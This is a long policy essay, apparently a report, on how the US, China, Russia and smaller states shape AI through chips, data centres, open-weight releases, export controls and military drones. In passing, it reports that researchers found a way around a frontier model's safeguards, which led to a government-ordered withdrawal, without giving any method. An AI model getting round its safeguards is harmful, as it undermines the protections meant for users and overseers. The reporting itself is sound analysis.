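American officials used general laws on exports and suppliers, and one court ruled against them. Chinese officials have rules and programmes designed for AI, and no independent court can stop them. This fits Segal's view that the Communist Party is in charge, but its control is stronger through some instruments than others.

China's leaders set priorities through plans. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the five-year plan for 2021–25 listed AI among the technologies to develop first. In October 2025 the Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Ministries and local governments then compete to show that they are carrying out these plans.

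The AI Plus programme, which the State Council announced in August 2025, is more concrete. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets are for how widely AI is used, and they don't specify how capable the best Chinese model should be. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, calls widespread adoption the programme's organising principle.

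Public money supports the targets. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. Beijing also subsidises the use of models and buys licences for them, because Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software. Public spending can also steer companies towards Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

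Under military-civil fusion, the Chinese state tries to move technology quickly from civilian companies to the People's Liberation Army. Segal notes that the interests of companies and the state don't always coincide. No leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused to let the military use its models for a particular purpose, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. The lack of known refusals may reflect agreement or fear, and outsiders have no good way to tell which.

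China's strictest controls on AI companies are its content rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and many providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee told developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and to make sure it refuses at least 95 percent of them. A company that fails can't offer its chatbot to the Chinese public. But the 2023 measures exempt developers who have not offered a service to the public in China, so a laboratory can train and study almost any model before it has to comply.

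Beijing has been less successful at choosing who should make discoveries, and how. In 2017 the science ministry gave Baidu the lead on self-driving cars, Alibaba on smart cities, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech. Large language models were not on the list, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot existed yet. After the R1 model made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, officials encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that technical problems had prevented the training from succeeding. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model.

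### Who chose open weights?

The decision to release open-weight models is the best test of whether the government or companies decide in China, because much of the country's influence in AI now depends on those releases. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights and attributes part of their success to state subsidies.

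The order of events suggests that the companies moved first. Alibaba released its first open Qwen model in August 2023, soon after the American company Meta released Llama 2. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, began publishing its models' weights in its first year. When R1 succeeded, competitors changed their minds. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, had argued that closed models were better, but in June 2025 his company released the weights of Ernie 4.5. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July. The State Council promised in August, as part of AI Plus, to support open-source AI communities.

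The state had some influence before then. The five-year plan for 2021–25 already encouraged companies to share source code, and a firm that published its work could expect approval. But the companies also had good commercial reasons to release open-weight models. They were short of chips, and an open-weight model can run on other people's chips. Foreign customers who won't send their data to China can run the model on their own machines. Competition among the companies that host open-weight models also pushes prices towards the cost of computing. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2 on one index of capability at a quarter of the price.

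Luong leaves open whether China's openness is a strategic preference or an adaptation to necessity. For the companies it was probably both. If Beijing had said nothing, Alibaba and DeepSeek would probably have released much the same models, because their reasons did not depend on a government programme. If Beijing had forbidden the releases, the companies would have stopped. The companies therefore made the choice, and the state saw no reason to use its power to overrule them.

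That may change as the models improve. A government that gains foreign users from open-weight models has little reason to interfere, but it might hesitate to let a company publish a model that can break into computers as well as Mythos can. American companies chose not to publish their models' weights, though no one ordered them to. According to the Manhattan Institute, the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

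### Stopping a release and directing research

Governments can stop a release with little effort. The Commerce Department needed only one letter, and Anthropic could comply within hours because customers reach its models through servers it controls. The same letter would have done little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) discusses this limit. It means that Beijing can forbid DeepSeek from releasing its next model but can't recall copies of the one it has already released.

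Directing research is much harder, because someone has to judge which untested ideas deserve chips and people. Officials could order Anthropic to withdraw Fable without knowing how to build it, but to have the company build something else, they would have needed their own experts or its willing help. Neither government has shown that it can direct research on frontier models. The June order concerns access to models that companies have already chosen to build, and the September accord leaves companies in control of training. In China, DeepSeek tried the chips that officials preferred, found that they didn't work, and went back to its previous ones.

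The power to stop a release can still influence research. The June letter cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that such controls could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic had already doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Afterwards it promised teams and computing power for research that the government also wanted.

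In the Pentagon contract case, the appeals court's majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't change the model after delivery. If that reasoning survives, companies that want Pentagon business have a reason to train their models to refuse fewer requests, which would affect the models' behavior more than their capabilities.

These cases count strongly against Bremmer's claim if sovereignty means final authority. Anthropic switched off its best public model on a Friday evening because of a letter that gave no details, and its foreign customers lost the model too. Washington made that decision in June and Anthropic carried it out, whereas Segal imagines companies deciding to cut off weaker states. Huawei's case showed that a technology company can't withstand pressure from a foreign government, and the cases of 2026 suggest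 that the same is true of an American company with hundreds of millions of users when the pressure comes from its own government.

They don't show that the government could override the whole industry. Anthropic was in some ways an easy target because the administration was already fighting it in court, Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and rivals were ready to serve its customers. An order against all the leading companies at once would have done far more economic damage and cut government agencies off from more of the systems they use.

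Governments also depend on companies to tell them what needs stopping. Commerce acted on Fable because Amazon's researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Government testers have completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, but they assess a model after the company has decided what to build. Companies usually make earlier choices, such as which training method to scale up or whether to let AI run more of the research, without any official present.

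## Can Russia shape the future of AI?

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told an audience of schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (Vanian, 2022). He revised that view on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, the annual conference of the state-controlled bank Sber, saying that even the latest generation of AI "no longer guarantees technological superiority" (Pravda.ru, 2026). In his view, a country that wants to lead must also reorganise its factories, offices and public services so that people and autonomous systems work well together.

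This may be a sound judgement, and it fits Ding and Dafoe's point that having a technology is not the same as adopting it widely. It is also a convenient view for a leader whose country can't build frontier models. Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!*, a Serbian version of a Moscow Times article, reports that in July Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, admitted that Russia could not compete with the leading American language models. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that in the November speech Putin remarked on the rising cost of the most advanced models and doubted they would pay off. As recently as December 2024 he had wanted Russia to lead the world in creating AI as well as in using it, according to RFE/RL (2025).

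Russia's position probably contributed to the change of mind, but that doesn't make the new view wrong. If the new view is right, it is worse news for Russia than the old one, because adoption is what Russia has historically done worst. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, recalls a Russian economic forum in 2016 at which Loren Graham of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that Russia had often developed new technologies and always failed to commercialise them. "You want the milk without the cow," Graham told his hosts. Herman Gref, who runs Sber, said in 2025 that most Russian industries were "millions of light years away from AI".

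### How far behind is Russia?

A common comparison gives Russia 1.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, China 30.9 and the United States 50.4, but these figures come from different counts. Kommersant's *ЦОД в России* (2026) attributes the Russian figure to NF Group, a property consultancy that added up commercial, corporate and state data centres at the start of 2026. The other two come from DC Market Insights. Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak also uses 1.8 gigawatts, in TASS's *Datacenters' installed capacity to grow to 4.3 GW*, and says it covers "useful computations". Counts that include cryptocurrency mining are much higher. One by Russia's grid operator reached 5.38 gigawatts in September 2026, according to iXBT's *В России стремительно растут мощности ЦОД* (2026).

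Estimates for the United States and China also vary. Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues put China at 32 gigawatts in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, while Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* (2026) puts it at 8.5 and the United States at 29.2. On these figures, American capacity is 16 to 28 times Russia's, and Chinese capacity is five to 18 times Russia's. Companies can now build a gigawatt site in about two years, and two such sites would exceed Russia's entire capacity. Novak expects Russia to have 4.3 gigawatts by 2030, but world capacity may nearly double by then, from 103 gigawatts to about 200, according to Kommersant's *Триллионы за вычисления* (2026). Russia's share would rise from slightly under 2 percent to slightly over.

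Measuring data centres in gigawatts probably overstates Russia's AI capacity, because a data centre can draw a lot of power without holding any AI chips. Trend's *Putin nariadil návrat k písacím strojom*, a Slovak article from April 2025, reports that Sber had obtained only about 9,000 graphics processors since the invasion of February 2022. Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in one year. That 55-fold gap equals about two and a half years of growth in training compute by the formula used above for China. The comparison is rough, since Microsoft buys chips for many customers and Sber is not the only Russian developer. But Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* puts the Russian lag at three to five years, so the formula at least doesn't overstate it.

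Russia can't easily make up the shortage at home. Its industry hopes to master 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030, while the leading AI companies already use 3-nanometre chips. Russian firms buy foreign chips through middlemen in other countries, and sometimes need a middleman even for a ChatGPT subscription, according to Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. Although Russia has plenty of energy, electricity is short around Moscow, where most of the data centres are and the grid is close to its limit. The Moscow region expected to add 66 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026 instead of the planned 199.

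The best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of Arena in late 2025, behind old versions of ChatGPT and Gemini.

Sanctions are only partly to blame for Russia's weakness in AI. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a supercomputer belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, ranked 19th in the world, so Russia was a respectable second-tier power in computing. The country has since lost about a tenth of its technology workers. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, now runs Nebius, a Dutch company with a contract worth billions of dollars to supply Microsoft with computing power. Kiselev thinks the deeper problem is weak property rights and courts, and points out that research spending as a share of the economy has hardly changed since 2010. Russia would therefore have trailed even without the war. But the invasion was probably still the Kremlin's most important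 decision about AI, because without it Russia would have had Nvidia chips, more of its engineers and perhaps Volozh's company.

### The October strikes

That war spread to data centres in 2026. Russia hit data centres in Ukraine in September, and Ukraine sent drones against five Russian ones in October, calling its response tit-for-tat. The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* lists strikes on three Yandex sites between 8 and 11 October, a Sber site on 14 October and a site serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October.

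All three of Yandex's supercomputers went out of service, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). The buildings cool their servers with filtered outside air, which may have spread the damage. Soot conducts electricity, so particles drawn in from a fire can short-circuit boards that the flames never touched. Four specialists told the Russian science publication T-invariant they were convinced the damage was serious, though Yandex has said little. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the sites hit in October held about 11 percent of the country's data-centre capacity and that full repairs could take six months. Replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years, according to Meduza. The actual recovery time depends mostly on how many processors survived.

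Russian policy made the strikes more effective. The law requires companies to keep their data inside Russia, which makes it "relatively easier to take down", according to Nick Reiners, a Eurasia Group analyst quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Ukraine, by contrast, had moved critical data to servers in allied countries. Russian firms are now looking for backup capacity in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). On 2 November Putin signed a decree that requires private data centres to reserve a tenth of their capacity for the state, which can claim it within 24 hours. The decree redistributes computing power without adding any, and customers already occupy nearly 90 percent of Russia's cloud capacity.

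A country that could order new chips would have recovered faster. Sanctions and drones worked together here, and neither was Moscow's choice.

### What the Kremlin has decided

Putin approved a national AI strategy in October 2019 and promised a more ambitious one in November 2023, warning that the West must not have a monopoly on AI, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West’s “AI monopoly”*. The strategy now aims for AI to contribute more than 11 trillion roubles (roughly $130 billion) to Russia's economy by 2030.

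By late 2025 the problem was who would carry out the strategy. The government had an analytical centre for AI, but KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025) explains that it lacked the administrative authority to manage the industry. In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission instead. Its members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service, the finance minister and Gref, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Every region had to set up a similar body by June. A law on support for AI took effect in July, and in September Putin ordered officials to collect training data centrally. In the November speech he proposed extending the strategy to 2036, and Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* reports that the commission will draft the changes.

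Most of these decisions organise people who already work on AI. They can't supply the chips Russia lacks, and a commission that includes the FSB is unlikely to persuade engineers who have left the country to return.

The most distinctive part of the policy is its insistence on "sovereign" models, which Russian companies build to the state's requirements. Putin gives two reasons. The first is that somebody abroad could "press a button" and switch everything off, as happened to Russian firms when Western software suppliers left. Washington's letter about Fable in June, which cut off every foreigner at once, suggests he is right to worry. The second reason is that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of users without their noticing.

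In practice, Russia's sovereign models rely on foreign ones. ČT24, the Czech public news channel, reports that the developers of Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's assistant Alice have used Western and Chinese models in training. It also reports that Russian companies widely run the Chinese open-weight models Qwen and DeepSeek on their own servers. The state oil company Rosneft has said that requiring models developed and trained only by Russian firms is technically unfeasible. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* concludes that Russia has changed suppliers without ending its dependence on foreign technology.

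Whether this is a problem depends on which of Putin's reasons one takes seriously. Beijing can't switch off an open-weight model that is already on a Russian server. It could only withhold the next version. Values are harder to deal with, since Chinese developers train their models to uphold "core socialist values", which aren't the Kremlin's. Even Russian models can depart from the Kremlin's line. RFE/RL reports that Alice once refused to acknowledge monuments in Ukraine to the nationalist Stepan Bandera, although the Kremlin had justified the war by claiming that Ukraine is full of Nazis.

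### If Russia had given up on AI

If Russian companies and the Russian army had stopped all work on AI in early 2022, the field would have advanced at almost exactly the same pace. No Russian laboratory is near the frontier, and the engineers who emigrated now contribute to progress elsewhere.

Russia would hardly change what kind of AI exists either, at least outside its own borders. Sber hopes to sell other governments the kind of AI it is building for Russia's. Alexander Vedyakhin, a Sber executive, says that countries in the global South want help adapting GigaChat so that it won't produce content they consider undesirable, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. This business is plausible and could matter to a few countries. But China had rules requiring chatbots to be politically obedient by 2023, and its open-weight models are better than Russia's, so a government that wanted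 such a chatbot could use a Chinese model instead.

On distribution, Russia is mainly a customer. Gref discussed buying Chinese chips for GigaChat when Putin visited China in May. Chinese chipmakers already have more orders at home than they can fill, so Russia would have to wait or pay more. Mint, summarising a New York Times report, describes unease in Russia about relying too much on Chinese technology. Russia can offer China energy and experience of modern war, which may help it get some chips but are unlikely to give it any say over what Chinese laboratories develop.

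Military use is different because an army can use AI widely without a single large training cluster. A small model that helps a drone recognise a vehicle can run on a cheap board. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian military technology, says in World Finance's *Russia's other AI war* that Russia depends on Nvidia chips for military AI, and on hobbyists' computers such as the Raspberry Pi. Such goods are hard to stop with export controls. Russia also has years of combat data. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* reports that Russia recently announced plans to share records of drone attacks with developers for training their systems. The same article notes that military AI programmes still draw on the civilian chips and specialists that are now scarce. Ukraine collects combat data too, and has often been quicker to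 use it.

Russia's largest effect on military AI may come from having started the war. Ukraine and its allies would presumably have adopted AI-guided drones more slowly without the invasion. The Crimean War, in which Russia was the main combatant on one side, similarly sped up the adoption of railways in Sweden. The attacks on data centres could have a similar effect. Iranian drones had already damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and since October any government planning a large computing site has had to think about air defence. Russian authorities are considering underground data centres, which would cost about 40 percent more.

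Influence operations also don't require a frontier model. Russians ran fake American accounts by hand during the 2016 US election, before chatbots could write the posts. AI makes such work cheaper, and the operators can use other countries' models. OpenAI has repeatedly banned accounts behind Russian campaigns, but it can't stop the operators from using models they have downloaded. How much difference AI makes is hard to judge, because it is much easier to count posts than to find out whether they changed anyone's mind. Russia would still run these campaigns without AI, though they would probably be fewer or clumsier.

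Russia's remaining route to influence is rule-making. It has a veto in the UN Security Council, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so it can block a text that most governments want. It can't stop the United States and China from reaching their own agreement, or the European Union from passing a law. Its objection may also make no difference at times, because the United States has opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons too. Russian opposition would decide the outcome only if the other large military powers were ready to sign, and so far they haven't been.

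By the counterfactual test, Russia is a great power in the military use of AI, but in setting rules for AI it is one only when everyone else agrees. Despite its very large army, it has only middling influence over the pace, kind and distribution of AI. Putin has claimed that Russia is one of three countries able to build their own models for sensitive government and military work. In July, Peskov said that Russia was among the five countries in the race and might narrow the gap with "superhuman efforts".

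## How much do smaller states matter?

Russia has a large army but makes little that AI developers elsewhere need. The Netherlands has a much smaller army, but the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government can hold back a distant country's chip industry by refusing export licenses. Other states can draw influence from money, energy or large markets, and Ukraine has influenced foreign armies by showing what cheap drones can do in a war.

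### Supplies that nobody can quickly replace

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, made by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Extremely smooth mirrors guide the light, because lenses would absorb it. A rival would have to match ASML's suppliers as well as ASML itself. Two of the most important suppliers are the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf, according to UA.News' *Premier Holandii nazwał amerykański projekt ustawy o chipach skrajnie nierozważnym*, a Polish-language report. ASML also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can make fairly advanced chips, but with more steps and more waste.

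Taiwan's advantage depends more on experience. Intel and Samsung can buy the same machines as TSMC, but a modern chip goes through hundreds of steps, and a factory pays off only if most of its chips work. Engineers learn how to make that happen by running a process at high volume for years. Customers also design each chip for one manufacturer's process, so they can't simply send the design elsewhere. Even TSMC, which announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020, began volume production there only in late 2024.

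South Korea dominates the market for the stacked high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50 percent of the revenue and Samsung 33 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The American firm Micron had most of the rest. China's CXMT has 9 percent of the wider market for working memory, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). It has only begun to make the stacked kind. Korea is probably the easiest of the three to replace, since Micron already makes the same product, but Micron would need years to fill a gap of that size.

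### Do the suppliers choose freely?

The Dutch and Japanese governments have restricted sales of chipmaking tools several times, usually after Washington asked them to or acted first.

| Technology | What Washington did | What its allies did |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Lobbied the Dutch in 2019 | The Netherlands let ASML's licence for China lapse in June 2019 |
| Newer DUV machines and other tools | Restricted American exports in October 2022 | The Netherlands and Japan both announced controls in March 2023 |
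| Two older DUV models | Restricted them alone in October 2023 | The Netherlands took over the licensing in September 2024 |
| Servicing of machines in China | Members of Congress introduced a bill in April 2026 | The Netherlands opposes it |

In 2019 Washington needed Dutch help to stop ASML from selling an EUV lithography machine to China. It could block the sale of a foreign machine only if American parts made up more than 25 percent of its content, and ASML's was below that threshold, according to eeNews Europe's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography*. So the secretary of state lobbied the Dutch government, and American officials gave the prime minister an intelligence report, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The Dutch did not renew ASML's export licence, and the company has still not shipped an EUV machine to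 China. Their decision may be the most important one about AI that any smaller state has made. But if they had renewed the licence, Washington might have lowered the threshold and blocked the sale itself.

Both allies describe their later controls as their own. The Dutch trade minister's letter to parliament, in Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), mentions talks with "international partners" but names neither the United States nor China. One of its three aims is to preserve Dutch technological leadership, which the Netherlands would want anyway. Tokyo also said it was not aligning with American measures, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*, and its rules don't restrict re-exports. But Arab News (2023) reports that Washington had asked both countries to take similar steps. In Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch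 Premier Says* (2025), Dick Schoof, then Dutch prime minister, said that the Biden administration "pushed very hard", but also that the two countries "are aligned" on China. The allies probably shared some of Washington's worries but would not have acted when they did without American pressure.

The allies had more freedom over timing and scope. Japan's rules took effect nine months after the American ones. China's main memory makers have now stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The stockpile would presumably be smaller if the allies had moved as early and as broadly as Washington wanted.

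That freedom has shrunk. In October 2023 Washington restricted exports of two older models of ASML's chipmaking machines on the grounds that they contained some American parts. The Dutch took over the licensing a year later, largely by agreeing to the American restrictions. They adopted the American wording on lithography, according to tportal's Croatian-language report *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*.

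The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by giving allies 150 days to match American controls on tools and servicing. If they didn't, the United States would impose the controls on their companies directly. It would base this on the American technology in the tools, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that every tool contains some. Servicing matters because ASML has more than 300 systems in China, and IO+ reports that without maintenance the factories using them would produce more and more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

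The Dutch trade minister told the lower house of parliament in May 2026 that each country is responsible for its own export controls. By December the dispute had spread to the EU. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the EU's trade commissioner as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Supporters of the US bill hope to attach it to the annual defence bill. If it passes, the Dutch could in theory threaten to withhold ASML's machines from American chipmakers, but this would also hurt ASML, so Washington may not believe the threat.

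### Money, energy and markets

Few states have a supplier like ASML, but many can offer AI firms investors, electricity or customers. Chatham House argues that this could help spread the AI industry across more countries. High defence budgets in countries such as Israel, South Korea and Ukraine give local AI firms a buyer. Foreign governments also have more reason to want another supplier as American AI companies work more closely with the US military. Washington's order over Fable gave them a further reason.

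The paper describes three races: to build the best models, to spread AI through an economy and to find uses for it. Smaller states are better placed in the last two. If investors lost patience with the cost of frontier models, cheaper open models might become good enough for most buyers, and the richest companies would lose some of their advantage. Chatham House calls its scenarios speculative, and investors have not lost patience so far. It counted more than $300 billion of AI infrastructure spending by the big American cloud companies in 2025, and the industry's capital spending approached $1 trillion a year in 2026. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so an industry with suppliers in many countries could still depend on the United States and China.

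Rising costs may shut smaller states out of frontier development. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, point out that a country needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers at the same time, and that the scarcest sets the limit. Some take longer to obtain than others. A government might buy chips within a year but wait much longer for a power station. Their model is a causal diagram with no fitted numbers, so it explains how a country could get stuck but not which countries will. South Korea's national growth fund, which is partly for domestic models, is 100 trillion won (roughly $70 billion), less than a month of the industry's spending.

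The Gulf states are better able to pay. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts, nearly three times Russia's whole data-centre capacity. But supplying the campus with advanced chips requires American licences. Clancy and Naugle measure AI sovereignty partly as the share of a country's computing power that it controls independently, so by that standard a state could have enormous data centres but very little sovereignty. If the Gulf states refused to host data centres, companies would look for electricity elsewhere and probably build more slowly. The Gulf states can therefore affect the pace of AI and where it runs, but they have less influence over who controls it.

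The European Union's main asset is a market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model there, and the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Companies can comply or stay away, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld its multimodal Llama models. The EU can bind American companies in a way that no other outsider can, but it weakened the law because European firms and officials worried about falling behind faster American and Chinese competitors. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) recounts that early drafts required high-risk systems to be explainable, while the final text gives firms much more room to claim trade secrets.

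### Could a middle state act as a broker?

Tran proposes a role that requires less money. Nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, even with access to its weights. Some image classifiers, for instance, labelled huskies as wolves because of snow in the background. Governments therefore rely on tests, audits and certificates, much as drug regulators approve medicines without knowing exactly how they work. Washington and Beijing can't easily verify each other's claims about AI, so a technically capable country with ties to both, which Tran calls a "technological swing state", could certify systems and translate between their rules.

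Singapore published a framework for governing AI in 2019 that draws on several countries' standards, and much of its neighbours' data passes through its cables and data centres. India tries to change what governments negotiate about. As G20 host in 2023, it pushed the discussion of AI from security towards development, and Tran finds the same wording in later negotiations. South Korea tries to gain time. It is an American ally, but more than half its chip exports went to China in 2024, and it obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories.

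These three cases are better examples of states protecting their own interests than of brokerage. Seoul won its waivers because of its position in the chip industry, which has little to do with whether anyone can explain a model. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke the waivers. Tran also counts South Korea's favoured status under Biden's diffusion rule as a success, but Washington abandoned the rule within four months. None of the countries certified a Chinese model for Washington or an American one for Beijing. Tran acknowledges that the cases are selective and that the paper does not offer a complete causal theory.

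The great powers may not need a trusted third party to learn what a released model can do. British and American testers published an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after its launch. A third party would be more useful for checking unreleased models or a company's promises about how it trains its models.

### What spreads from a war

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that researchers have neglected wars other than those between great powers. These include wars between a great power and a smaller state, such as the war in Ukraine. They question the assumption that these wars pose a much smaller catastrophic risk than great-power war, and consider whether the two risks might be within a factor of ten of each other.

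In Ukraine, both armies can test AI under conditions that no training range reproduces, and the war has cut development cycles from years to months. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have spread the techniques by exchanging lessons and parts. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory, and lessons from Iranian designs used in Ukraine have improved weapons that later reached the Houthis and Hezbollah. The war has also led armies elsewhere to shift funds to autonomous systems and defences against drones.

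Kempkey and colleagues connect this with great-power war by multiplying together the usual rate of great-power crises, the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and a factor for the effect of smaller wars, where 1 means no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a crisis is 5 percent a year and one crisis in ten leads to war. The annual risk of war is then 0.5 percent, and a factor of 1.2 would raise it to 0.6 percent. Kempkey and colleagues don't estimate the factor, but they think smaller wars probably push it above 1, perhaps only slightly.

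They consider it close to certain that these wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but call the effect on great-power war "genuinely open". Cheap drones may favour defenders, which would make attacking less tempting. Much of the current investment in autonomous weapons may also have little to do with any particular war. Even the spread of skills is hard to trace. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but this growth came before reports that cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones.

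### From Ukraine to American squads

The spread of small attack drones from one army to another is easier to trace. Ukraine had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia, so it turned to cheap drones, many of which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. By 2023 both sides were using them in large numbers. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that drones now cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties. Ukraine's simplest models cost several hundred dollars each. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025) reports that the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone that the Pentagon bought widely, costs about $100,000 and has performed poorly against jamming.

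In July 2025 Pete Hegseth admitted in a memo that "our adversaries have a head start" in small drones. Defence Blog's *Pentagon orders rapid drone build-up* lists the memo's deadlines. The services had to set up experimental drone units by 1 September 2025 and give every squad cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026. All major training events must include drones by 2027. The squad deadline comes more than three years after such drones became common in Ukraine, and the services may not meet it.

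On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. In *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, notes that Ukraine and Russia had already created their own drone organisations, and complains that many foreign armies were too arrogant to learn from them earlier. The command does not exist yet. The president can create it, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may require a new law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* reports that the Pentagon also wants to spend nearly $55 billion on the drone group that is now part of the effort, but that Congress had not approved the money by mid-October.

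The United States is following Ukraine's example only in part. In 2023 the Pentagon began Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. It fell short, partly because its software often failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of drones. Newsmax connects the programme's urgency to fears that China could try to seize Taiwan as early as 2027. Hegseth's memo likewise gave priority to units in the Indo-Pacific. Without the war in Ukraine, the Pentagon would probably still be buying autonomous weapons to deter China, but it would have moved to cheap drones later and might not be planning a separate command.

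The lessons may also apply poorly to a war in the Pacific. Ukraine's small drones mostly fly short distances over land, whereas a war over Taiwan would involve long flights over water. Kempkey and colleagues cite a RAND assessment that cheap uncrewed systems could favour industrial powers that can make them in huge numbers. China already supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russia's drones, so it may gain more than Ukraine does from the lessons Ukraine has taught other armies.

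## Can rival governments agree to limit a technology?

Foreign armies saw what drones did in Ukraine and bought their own. In principle, their governments could have agreed to limit drones instead. A similar agreement to limit AI is the strongest decision great powers could make about the technology. When only one company or country holds back, competitors a few months behind it carry on. If the United States and China both held back and kept advanced chips from everyone else, nobody near the frontier could carry on. A joint limit would also let bitter rivals leave a race that neither can safely quit on its own.

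### Four technologies

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to a new UN commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous step in producing nuclear energy, starting with uranium mining. The idea came from a group of American officials and scientists who didn't think inspections would be enough. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. If the authority alone were allowed to run such plants, finding one run by a national government would prove a violation.

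The two sides disagreed above all about who should go first. Washington would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its own project while the Americans were still armed. Moscow proposed a ban first and controls afterwards. The commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

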